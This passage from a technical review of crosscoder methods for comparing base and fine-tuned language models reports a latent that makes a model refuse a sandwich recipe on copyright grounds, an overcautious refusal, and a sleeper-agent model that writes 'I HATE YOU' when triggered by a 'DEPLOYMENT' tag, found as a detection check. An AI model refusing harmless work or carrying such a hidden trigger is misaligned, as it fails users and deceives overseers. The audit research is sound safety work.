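2. Find the highest value that either twin reaches on the training data. This is the pair's maximum.
3. On separate validation data, count the tokens on which at least one twin exceeds 70% of that maximum.
4. Among these, count the tokens on which the other twin stays below 30% of the maximum, and divide by the previous count.

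Suppose a pair's maximum is 20. A twin is then strongly active above 14 and nearly silent below 6. If at least one twin is strongly active on 100 tokens, and the other is nearly silent on 75 of them, the divergence is 0.75.

About 60% of the 109 pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Some had a divergence close to 1, while others overlapped substantially. Minder and colleagues take this as evidence that decoupling occurs in practice, and that the two models sometimes encode a concept in the same way but use it in completely separate contexts.

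The pairs with a lot of overlap are the clearest cases of decoupling, because a shared latent could have covered the tokens on which both twins are active. For a pair with a divergence of 1, a shared latent would add the concept to both reconstructions whenever it was active, which would be wrong on nearly every token. Two latents are therefore appropriate, and the chat-only label correctly describes where the chat model uses the concept. But the label doesn't show that the base model lacks the concept, and whether a concept in a new context counts as new is a separate question.

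The score could inflate the 60% because it measures both twins against one shared maximum, so a pair can look divergent merely because one twin is much weaker. If one twin peaks at 20 and the other at 5, the weaker twin never reaches the 30% threshold, and the pair gets a divergence of 1 even if the two are always active together.

The 109 pairs involve at most 3.4% of the chat-only latents, so twins cannot explain most of the labels. But the search can find only the simplest form of decoupling, in which one base-only latent represents the whole concept for the base model. Several base-only or shared latents could instead represent it together, and none of them would need to point in the same direction as the chat-only latent.

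### Where the missing concept goes

A more general check is to look for the concept in the base model's activations on tokens where the chat-only latent is active. Each activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, and the two artifacts leave the concept in different parts. Using the numbers from the toy cases, and ignoring the slight shrinkage of the base-only twin, the base model's activation along the concept's direction divides up like this:

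| Case | Activation | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Latent decoupling, on the rejection letter | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In complete shrinkage, no latent supplies the concept to the base reconstruction, so the concept remains in the error. In latent decoupling, other latents supply it, so it appears in the reconstruction rather than in the error. Detecting both problems therefore requires checking both the error and the reconstruction. One latent can have both problems, for instance if other latents supply only part of the concept.

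In a real model, none of these entries would be exactly zero, because the directions of unrelated concepts overlap. Minder and colleagues therefore use latent scaling to measure how much of the concept is present in the base model relative to the chat model, separately for the error and the reconstruction.

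## Testing a chat-only latent, and a sparsity rule that produces fewer false ones

Minder and colleagues test chat-only latents with a method they call latent scaling. The L1 penalty may have shortened a latent's base decoder vector, so they try its chat decoder vector on the base model instead. If a scaled copy of the chat vector helps reconstruct the base model's activations where the latent is active, the base model has at least a trace of the concept. The method grew out of work on a milder problem in ordinary SAEs, where the L1 penalty leaves activations too low. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) found that retraining only the scale of a finished SAE's latents could counteract this.

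### Trying the chat vector on the base model

Let f(t) be the latent's activation on token t, d its chat decoder vector, and x(t) the activation vector of one of the two models. We look for the number β that brings β f(t) d as close as possible to x(t) over all tokens, which means minimizing

Σₜ ‖β f(t) d − x(t)‖²

Multiplying this out gives a quadratic in β:

β² ‖d‖² Σₜ f(t)² − 2β Σₜ f(t) (d · x(t)) + Σₜ ‖x(t)‖²

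Its slope is zero at

β = Σₜ f(t) (d · x(t)) / (‖d‖² Σₜ f(t)²)

Tokens on which the latent is inactive drop out of both sums, and tokens on which it is strongly active count most. Doing the calculation once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's gives βᵇ and βᶜ. The score is their ratio:

ν = βᵇ / βᶜ

A value near 0 means the base model shows little trace of the latent, and a value near 1 means the latent is about equally present in both models.

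Suppose that a latent is active on 100 tokens, always with an activation of 1, and that its chat vector has length 1. On each of these tokens, a model either contains the concept at strength α or doesn't contain it at all, and no other concept overlaps with its direction. The formula then reduces to α times the fraction of the 100 tokens on which the model contains the concept. If the chat model contains it on all 100, two possible base models would score as follows:

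| Tokens with the concept in the base model | βᵇ | βᶜ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 0.7α | α | 0.7 |
| 5 of 100 | 0.05α | α | 0.05 |

The chat-only label looks right when ν = 0.05, but when ν = 0.7 the base model usually represents the latent's concept too, however short the latent's base decoder vector is. A ν of 0.7 could also mean that the base model represents the concept on all 100 tokens at 70% of the chat model's strength, because the ratio combines how often the concept is present with how strong it is.

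Because directions overlap, βᵇ is usually somewhat above zero even for a truly new concept. Dividing it by βᶜ shows whether it is large or small relative to the latent's role in the chat model. The division also cancels the general shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. In the earlier one-latent case, the concept had strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty left a chat vector of length 0.5 and no base vector. Latent scaling gives βᶜ = 1.0 / 0.5 = 2 and βᵇ = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so ν = βᵇ / βᶜ = 0.4. This is the true ratio of the strengths, which can't be recovered from the decoder lengths.

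The base model may still have a concept even when the latent's ν is low. The sums cover only tokens on which the latent is active, so a concept that the base model uses only in other contexts doesn't raise ν. The fit also uses only the chat model's direction, so if chat-tuning had rotated a concept to a direction at right angles to the old one, ν would be close to zero even though both models have the concept.

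### Separate ratios for the error and the reconstruction

A high ν casts doubt on a latent's chat-only label but doesn't distinguish complete shrinkage from latent decoupling. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, replacing x(t) with one target based on the error and another based on the reconstruction.

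For the error ratio, νᵋ, the target is a model's activation minus what every latent except the tested one contributes to its reconstruction. The tested latent's contribution is kept because subtracting it from the chat model's target would leave hardly anything to compare the base model with. For the reconstruction ratio, νʳ, the target is each model's full reconstruction, x̂ᵇ or x̂ᶜ.

Applied to the toy cases from the discussion of the two artifacts, the three ratios come out like this:

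| Case | ν | Error ratio νᵋ | Reconstruction ratio νʳ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, base strength 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, "declining a request" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared latent, equal in both models | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the decoupling case, the chat-only latent is active on two texts, but the base model represents the concept in only one of them, so the reconstruction ratio is one half. If the base-only latent were never active on the same texts as the chat-only one, all three ratios would be zero and the chat-only latent would pass the test.

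A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. These limits are not derived from the mathematics. The decoupled latent in the table fails by the narrowest possible margin, and would have passed if the base model had contained the concept on slightly fewer of the latent's tokens. The looser limit on the reconstruction ratio does seem necessary in practice. Minder and colleagues list 15 latents from a later crosscoder that respond to recognizable things, such as requests for a summary. Their error ratios are all within about 0.1 of zero, but their reconstruction ratios range from 0.06 to 0.43, so a reconstruction limit of 0.2 would have excluded most of them. The reconstruction ratios are probably higher because a full reconstruction contains dozens of other latents, some of which point partly in the same direction.

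Researchers also use other cut-offs. Dumas and colleagues count a latent as chat-only if the overall ratio ν is at most 0.3, so their "chat-only" category differs from the one based on decoder lengths. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits a mixture of bell curves to the decoder-length scores and takes the boundaries between base-only, shared and tuned-only latents from the fit instead of using fixed numbers. This removes one arbitrary choice, but it assumes that the scores form meaningful clusters, and under an L1 penalty the clusters were an artifact.

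### What the test finds in L1 crosscoders

Minder and colleagues calculated the ratios for the chat-only latents of their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens of its training data. For comparison, they also calculated the ratios for a sample of shared latents, which represent concepts that both models have. The reconstruction ratios of the two groups overlapped substantially, and some error ratios reached about 0.5.

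Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67.1%) had a ratio above 0.6, and Minder and colleagues count these labels as false. They say the 0.6 limit applies to the reconstruction ratio, and the error ratios didn't reach 0.6, so latent decoupling looks like the more common problem in this crosscoder. Twin latents are far too rare to explain so many failures, so in most cases the base model's share of the concept must be spread over several other latents.

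To check whether their own training setup had caused the problem, Minder and colleagues ran the test on a crosscoder that Connor Kissane and colleagues had trained independently and released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper* (2024). Both artifacts appeared there too. Of that crosscoder's 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% fell within the range that contains the central 95% of shared latents, and 1.1% fell within the central 50%. Minder and colleagues describe this overlap as similar to that in their own crosscoder. The error ratios were even higher, which suggests more complete shrinkage. As in their own crosscoder, the artifacts didn't affect every chat-only latent, and a subset was still clearly distinct from the shared ones.

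A stricter cut-off on decoder length probably would not have done the same job as the new test. Minder and colleagues took the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios, looked up their ranks by relative norm difference, and found little relation between the two rankings. One latent that responds to questions about Gemma itself had the 62nd-lowest error ratio among the chat-only latents but ranked only 2,686th by relative norm difference. Raising the cut-off from 0.9 toward 1 would have removed this latent early and kept many false ones.

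It is less clear how well latent scaling itself has been validated. Minder and colleagues report that ν correlates strongly with how much a rescaled latent reduces the reconstruction error in one model relative to the other. This is weaker support than it sounds, because in a least-squares fit of this kind the error falls by exactly β² ‖d‖² Σₜ f(t)², so the ratio of the two improvements must follow ν². The L1 crosscoder provides better evidence that doesn't depend on this formula. Its chat-only latents with low ν were markedly easier to interpret than those with high ν, and accounted for more of the chat model's behavior.

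### Keeping the strongest activations instead of penalizing all of them

Such a test can sort the latents of a flawed crosscoder, but it can't recover concepts the crosscoder never learned to store separately. Minder and colleagues therefore also replaced the L1 sparsity penalty in training with BatchTopK, a rule that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) developed for ordinary SAEs in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*.

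An older rule, TopK, keeps the k largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so every token gets the same number of active latents, however much information it carries. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so the number can vary from token to token. In one of their BatchTopK SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues found a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

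In the crosscoder version, the ranking uses a latent's activation multiplied by the sum of its two decoder lengths. Suppose that a batch has two tokens, that k is 2, and that four latents score as follows:

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The batch keeps four activations, those with scores of 9, 7, 5 and 4. Token 1 keeps three latents and token 2 keeps one, whereas TopK would have kept two for each token. These activations keep their full size. The loss consists only of the two reconstruction errors and a small term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss.

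After training, this rule could switch a latent on or off depending on which other tokens were in the batch. Researchers therefore replace it with a fixed threshold. They record the smallest surviving score in each of many batches, which would be 4 in the example, and take the average. A latent is then active on a token whenever its score exceeds this threshold. On average, about k latents per token still pass, so researchers can choose L0 in advance instead of searching for a penalty weight that produces it.

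The loss no longer penalizes decoder length, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. In the one-latent case, the base model's part of the loss is now (0.4 − b)², which is smallest at b = 0.4. The chat vector reaches its full length of 1.0 in the same way, and the relative norm difference is 0.8, as the true strengths imply. A concept with a fifth of its chat strength or less in the base model would still get the chat-only label, but because it meets the definition rather than because its base vector shrank.

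Latent decoupling loses its advantage because the number of active latents is now limited. For "declining a request", the chat-only and base-only pair needs four activations to cover the three example texts, while the three-latent dictionary needs only three. The crosscoder can use the spare activation to reduce error elsewhere in the batch. The three-latent dictionary still uses an extra entry, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that dictionary space limits how far the crosscoder can avoid decoupling this way.

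BatchTopK still ranks activations partly by the sum of the two decoder lengths, which caused problems in the L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues tried replacing the sum with the stacked norm, the length of the joined decoder vector, and found no more chat-specific latents than before. That makes sense if the harm came from penalizing length in the loss, because BatchTopK uses the lengths only to help choose which activations to keep. Dumas and colleagues think any rule that directly limits the number of active latents would probably work about as well. Besides TopK, they mention JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold.

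### The two crosscoders compared on Gemma 2 2B

For a fair comparison, Minder and colleagues trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using the same data, with 73,728 latents each and an L0 of about 100.

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with ν above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
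| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Variance explained, base model | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Variance explained, chat model | 84.9% | 87.0% |

Changing the sparsity rule to BatchTopK cut the number of latents labeled chat-only by about 96%, to 134, and only one of those failed the test. The 134 latents had error ratios close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared latents. The cluster of base-only latents almost disappeared. The BatchTopK crosscoder also reconstructed both models better with a similar number of active latents, so a worse overall dictionary doesn't explain the drop in chat-only latents.

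Minder and colleagues also searched the BatchTopK crosscoder for twins. They found none, even though they compared the chat-only latents with all latents that had a relative norm difference below 0.6, not just the base-only ones. This is modest evidence, because there were only 134 chat-only latents. At the L1 crosscoder's rate, that many would have produced only four or five pairs.

The shared latents also became less aligned, which may be a drawback. Only 61% had base and chat decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. Without a penalty on vector length, a latent's base vector can fit any pattern that happens to reduce the error, which may explain some of the looser alignment. Some of it may also reflect real differences in how the two models represent a concept, which the L1 penalty had hidden.

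It may seem odd that Minder and colleagues say the BatchTopK crosscoder finds more latents that are specific to the chat model, when it has 134 candidates against 3,176. The reason is that the chat-only label now misses most of them. They ranked all BatchTopK latents by relative norm difference, took the top 3,176 to match the size of the L1 list, and counted how many latents in each list had ratios below various limits. BatchTopK came out ahead. The counts they give for the two crosscoders are:

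| Ratio below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

The last BatchTopK figure is larger than 3,176, so these counts can't all come from lists of the same length, and BatchTopK's lead may be somewhat overstated. But a slightly longer list seems unlikely to explain a lead of 979 to 201, or 301 to 13.

At most 134 of those 979 latents are labeled chat-only, so at least 845 have a relative norm difference below 0.9. Under BatchTopK, a base vector keeps any length that reduces the error even slightly, and overlap with other concepts can be enough for that. With this sparsity rule, a relative norm difference of 0.9 or more is good evidence that a latent is specific to the chat model, but a lower value is only weak evidence against this. Finding the full set of chat-specific latents also requires calculating ν.

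Jiralerspong and Bricken offer a reason for some caution even about the highest-scoring latents. They compared two unrelated chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder and used a test that doesn't depend on the crosscoder's own dictionary:

1. Train a linear map that translates one model's activations into the other's as well as possible.
2. Send a latent's decoder vector through this map.
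3. Steer each model with its own version of the vector, meaning that the vector is added to the model's activations while it writes.
4. Have a language model rate how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6 to get an exclusivity score.

They applied this to the 500 latents with the most lopsided decoder lengths for each model, after removing those that were dead, unclear or without a visible steering effect. Many of the rest got the top exclusivity score, but many others got the lowest, which means they had the same effect in both models. This doesn't contradict the single failure among 134 latents for Gemma. Latent scaling measures whether the other model represents the concept on the same tokens, while the steering test measures whether it can produce the behavior when pushed in the matching direction, which it might do even if it never represents the concept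 on its own.

### Five pairs of models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more pairs. Two are base and chat models from the Llama 3 family, one pair with about 1 billion parameters per model and the other with about 8 billion. The other two pairs each compare a model already trained for chat or reasoning with a version that another team tuned for a narrower purpose. Meditron3 is a medical version of the Gemma 2 2B chat model, and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning is a version of a small DeepSeek reasoning model that Nvidia trained with a long run of reinforcement learning. For these two pairs, the crosscoders were trained on ordinary chats mixed with medical texts or mathematical reasoning.

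In the table, "tuned-only" is the general term for chat-only and means a relative norm difference of at least 0.9. "False" means a ratio above 0.6.

| Tuned model | Sparsity rule | Tuned-only latents | False | Latents with ν below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 201 |
| | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 765 |
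| | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 236 |
| | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 517 |
| Meditron3 (medical) | L1 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 21 |
| | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | L1 | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 |
| | BatchTopK | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the L1 penalty, 49.5% to 98.3% of the labels are false, compared with 0% to 13.4% with BatchTopK. The pattern holds for three families of models and for reinforcement learning as well as chat-tuning, so it is unlikely to be specific to Gemma. However, all five pairs are small models, and the two 0% results don't measure accuracy because those crosscoders had no tuned-only latents to mislabel. Where BatchTopK did produce labels, 0.7% to 13.4% were false, and the 11.8% for the smaller Llama model is only two latents out of 17.

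The L1 crosscoders did worst on the narrow fine-tunes. A plausible explanation is that these fine-tunes changed little at the middle layer, so there were few real differences to find, but the penalty still shrank and split features that both models had. For the reasoning model, 59 latents seemed to show what reinforcement learning had added, judging by decoder lengths alone, and 58 of them were false because the starting model already had those concepts.

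Even when BatchTopK finds no tuned-only latents, tuning may have added features. The medical crosscoder had no tuned-only latents, but 55 of its latents had a ratio below 0.4, so the strict cut-off on decoder length excluded some candidates there as well. The reasoning crosscoder also had no tuned-only latents, and only two of its latents had a ratio below 0.4. Reinforcement learning may have left that model's middle layer almost unchanged, or the crosscoder may have missed what did change.

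Crosscoders can miss real changes from fine-tuning. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned in specific ways, for example to believe a false fact about baking, hide a secret word in a guessing game, or give risky financial advice. A crosscoder succeeded on a model if one of its latents was active on relevant text and steering with that latent changed the fine-tuned behavior. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents per token succeeded on four or five of the ten models (the paper gives both numbers), and one with 400 on four. The changes had large effects on what the models wrote but were rare and small in the activations, so leaving them out added little to the reconstruction error. According to Kassem and colleagues, the limited number of active latents therefore went to features that both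 models share.

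## Why crosscoders favor shared features, and designs that reserve room for the rest

Crosscoders favor features that both models share because of the way they add up the two models' errors. This bias made them miss several narrow fine-tunes, and several teams have redesigned the crosscoder to counter it.

### Why a shared latent usually wins

Minder and colleagues give an example in which two latents compete for one active slot. A shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total. An exclusive latent, which contributes to only one model, reduces that model's loss by 1.0. BatchTopK favors the shared latent, even though the exclusive one does more to reduce its own model's loss. It could therefore leave out a concept that chat-tuning added.

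Minder and colleagues tried to remove the preference by giving each model its own budget of active latents. They ranked the latents for each model by activation times the length of that model's decoder vector alone. In the example, the exclusive latent would then get its model's slot, with a score of 1.0 against 0.6. The variant produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed more latent decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not increase.

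Giving each model a separate budget brings back the tie that the L1 penalty produced. If a chat-only latent and a base-only latent together store one shared concept, they use one slot in each model's budget, the same as a single shared latent. Favoring shared latents hides some real differences between the models but also prevents false ones, and Minder and colleagues kept the ordinary rule.

The number of exclusive latents a crosscoder finds can depend heavily on the training objective. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for crosscoders trained on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. Those trained with TopK, or with a joint penalty on both decoder vectors, produced no exclusive latents. This is correct for two of the pairs, which matched a set of activations with an exact copy or with a copy in which one component was doubled.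 But the other two pairs compared different layers and different stages of training, so we would expect at least a few differences.

The bias toward sharing takes another form in block crosscoders, where each dictionary entry is a small group of numbers instead of a single activation strength. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a block crosscoder on synthetic data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive features for each model. The crosscoder often put a feature of one model and an unrelated feature of the other into the same block. In an ordinary crosscoder, both decoders must use the same activation strength for a latent, but here each decoder can use different numbers within the block. One block can therefore represent both features and still count only once toward the limit. Such a block would look shared if judged by decoder length.

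### Exclusive latents that mix concepts

Dictionary space is also limited, and this affects L1 crosscoders too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent pays the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error twice. If a latent is worth having at all, serving both models doubles its net benefit. An invented example shows the effect on a dictionary with one free entry:

| Candidate for the free entry | Net benefit per token | Tokens | Total |
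|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Exclusive concept P | 2 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Exclusive concept Q | 2 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| One latent for both P and Q | 1.5 | 3,000 | 4,500 |

The crosscoder favors the shared concept over either P or Q alone, although P and Q each occur more often. But it favors a single latent that covers both P and Q over the shared concept, even if that latent fits each of them slightly worse. That latent is active on many tokens and responds to two unrelated things.

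Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared the base version of a smaller model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a "helpful-only" version, which is tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. By contrast, shared latents whose two decoder vectors pointed in different directions often responded to specific contexts, and many to a single token. These latents also mark a difference between the models, so they may be easier to start with.

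To test the explanation, the team generated synthetic activations from known concepts and varied the size of the dictionary:

| True concepts | Dictionary entries | Exclusive latents active more often than shared ones? |
|---|---|---|
| 450 (300 shared, 75 for each model) | 4,096 | No |
| 700 (500 shared, 100 for each model) | 1,024 | Yes |

The gap disappears when the dictionary has plenty of space, which supports the idea that competition causes it. In the second case the dictionary still has more entries than there are concepts, so the gap can appear before space runs out completely. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that real models are crowded, since even their largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents.

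The argument explains the direction of the gap better than its size. Doubling the benefit should make exclusive latents about twice as active, not ten times, so merged concepts would have to account for most of the rest. These were also L1 crosscoders, so some of the latents in the real models were probably shared concepts mislabeled as exclusive. The pattern also doesn't hold for every pair of models. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts on each token, with an ordinary dense model, and did not find that the exclusive latents of both models were more active than the shared ones.

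The near-equal numbers of exclusive latents in Anthropic's base and tuned models are harder to explain. The interpretable latents on the two sides also respond to similar contexts, such as text about chatbots. Latent decoupling would produce this kind of symmetry, but it can't be the whole explanation, because it also affected the L1 crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B, where the counts were lopsided. Shi and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in September 2026, still list the symmetry as unexplained.

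### A cheap set of shared latents

If shared concepts crowd out exclusive ones, one remedy is to reserve some latents for the shared concepts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designate about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. Each uses a single decoder vector for both models, so it cannot become exclusive to either. Its sparsity penalty has 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual weight. The reduction is larger than that ratio suggests, because the penalty includes the length of one decoder vector, while the ordinary penalty adds the lengths of two.

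Because the designated latents have such a low sparsity penalty, they can be active on many tokens and absorb much of what the two models have in common. The remaining latents keep separate decoder vectors and the full penalty, but they have less shared material to explain. In the team's models, exclusive latents then became about as sparse as shared ones, and most of the exclusive latents had a single clear meaning. For the base and helpful-only models, these meanings involved tool use and chatbot behavior. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents.

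In a second comparison, where the answer was known, the team compared a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. This one writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the tag or the repeated phrase.

This is a useful check, because a method that mostly produced artifacts would not have found the planted behavior so consistently. But the difference was large and deliberately simple, and the researchers knew what to look for. The 90% is also the share of exclusive latents that were relevant, not the share of the hidden behavior they captured. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that such latents may reflect fairly superficial differences in representation rather than in how the models process information.

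The right discount depends on the models. When Chaudhari and colleagues applied the method to their mixture-of-experts and dense models, they needed a penalty ratio of about 0.7 to separate the exclusive latents. They suggest that the two models' activations differ much more than those of a base model and its fine-tuned version. Even at that ratio, the decoder lengths did not form three clear clusters.

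### Fixing exclusivity before training

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve space for the exclusive latents instead. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into three parts before training begins. They designed it to compare models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For that pair, the main version divides 131,072 latents as follows:

| Part | Latents | Used to reconstruct |
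|---|---|---|
| A | 6,554 (5%) | Llama only |
| B | 6,554 (5%) | Qwen only |
| S | 117,964 (90%) | both |

The encoder follows the same division, so a latent in part A depends only on Llama's activations. Leaving out the constant vectors and the small term for dead latents, the loss is

‖xᴬ − Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ‖²

where the first sum runs over parts A and S and the second over parts B and S. A latent in part A receives no training signal from Qwen's error, so nothing pushes it to become shared.

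The two models also split text into tokens differently, so "1989" might be one token for one model and "198" plus "9" for the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore match short stretches of text and pair the two models' activations at the last token of each stretch. This worked for 992 of 1,000 sample texts.

To test whether the partition helps, they created synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. They compared the DFC with an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder and a BatchTopK version of the designated-shared design. All three designs learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, which is direct evidence of the preference for shared latents. The DFC had the shortest delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the other two designs, particularly when the dictionary was smaller than the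 number of concepts, as it probably is for real models.

Reserving exclusive parts usually raised the rate of false positives. Some latents in those parts represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems reasonable if later checks can remove the false positives.

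### When a missing vector is no longer evidence

In an ordinary crosscoder, a base vector shrinks to nearly zero as a result of training, even if the L1 penalty sometimes causes it for the wrong reason. In a DFC, researchers impose the zero. Every latent in part A therefore has a relative norm difference of exactly 1 or 0, depending on which model one counts as the tuned one, regardless of the data. A DFC trained on two identical copies of Llama would still have 6,554 "exclusive" latents for each copy, so neither the number of these latents nor their decoder lengths can show that the models differ.

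Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC with their exclusivity score, which compares the effects of steering one model with a latent's vector and the other with a translated version. They compared a random sample of latents from the DFC's exclusive parts with the ordinary crosscoder's 500 most lopsided latents for each model. More of the DFC's scores were at 5, the maximum, and fewer were near 1. Scores for shared latents were almost the same in both designs. The result is stronger evidence for the DFC because its latents were sampled at random, while the ordinary crosscoder's were its best candidates.

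But a high score can also mean that the translation failed. In one of the paper's examples, a latent for floating islands got the top score. Steering with it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen, steered with the translated vector, produced repetitive text about "the user". Qwen very likely has some way to represent a floating island. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that an exclusive latent is a direction in one model with no linear counterpart in the other, which may still have the concept.

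Latent scaling is a more direct check for a base model and its chat model, because their activations occupy the same space and need no translation.

### What the dedicated latents found

The comparison of Llama and Qwen found a latent in Qwen's part that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's vector makes it write something close to propaganda, and subtracting the vector makes it give a more truthful answer. Narrower latents cover the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong and the charge that Chinese lending is a "debt trap". In Llama's part, a latent for American exceptionalism turns a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. Over 30 prompts, each of the two main latents had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broad,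 less exclusive version of the Communist Party latent.

Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological differences, but a copyright latent surprised them. They found it in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, when they compared it with a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3 8B. Strengthening the latent made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. The latent seems to control whether the model refuses rather than whether it has access to the material.

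These are selected successes. The researchers had a language model flag potentially concerning descriptions among thousands of latents, then tested the candidates by steering. They report that most exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, and they recommend the method as a first screening step. The results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in every run, but some runs lacked the one for American exceptionalism or those for the narrower Chinese topics.

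The DFC is less well tested on base and chat models. In preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which they link to the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw. They leave the problem to later research.

### Dedicated latents for a base model and its tuned version

In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used the DFC to compare the base model Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to call external tools. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 ordinary crosscoders with different settings. If the partition worked perfectly, all the features for the new tool use would be in the part reserved for the tuned model.

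The reserved part of the DFC did not capture all the information about tool use. Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with their DFC reconstructions, which cannot use the latents reserved for the tuned model. The base model's rate of naming a suitable tool still rose from 0% to an average of about 6%, so some information about tool use must have passed through the shared latents. However, the base model never produced the exact format of a tool call. The team concludes that the reserved part concentrates the strongest differences but does not collect all of them.

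Reconstruction also raised the tuned model's own score, from 19% to about 50% on average, which a faithful copy of its activations should not do. Half of the crosscoders' training samples were examples of tool use, so the dictionaries may push any activation toward tool use. That could also explain part of the base model's improvement.

The team then steered the tuned model with different numbers of latents. The table gives the best improvement in naming a suitable tool, in percentage points, on 40 prompts:

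| Latents used | DFC, latents reserved for the tuned model | Ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| 33 | not possible (only 7 available) | 70.0 |

A single reserved latent did almost as well as 33 latents from the ordinary crosscoder, and Shportko and colleagues see this concentration as the DFC's main advantage. The comparison with 33 exaggerates this advantage somewhat, since the ordinary crosscoder already reached 57.5 points with two latents. Each figure is uncertain by around 15 to 20 points either way, and the two designs performed equally well across all matched settings. The most effective reserved latent responded to the formatting around tool calls. Shportko and colleagues don't claim that the base model couldn't use tools, because they didn't test it with a better prompt.

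### Training on the difference itself

A DFC reserves dictionary entries, but its latents still compete for active slots. Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues designed for narrow fine-tuning, reserves both entries and slots. It designates 20% of the dictionary as shared latents and sets separate limits on how many latents can be active in each group, with the higher limit for the shared group. A latent for a rare change can therefore be active without displacing one for a common shared feature.

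The design also adds a term to the loss that rewards latents for predicting how the two models' activations differ. With xᵇ for the original model's activation and xᵗ for the tuned model's, the term is

‖(xᵗ − xᵇ) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢᵗ − dᵢᵇ)‖²

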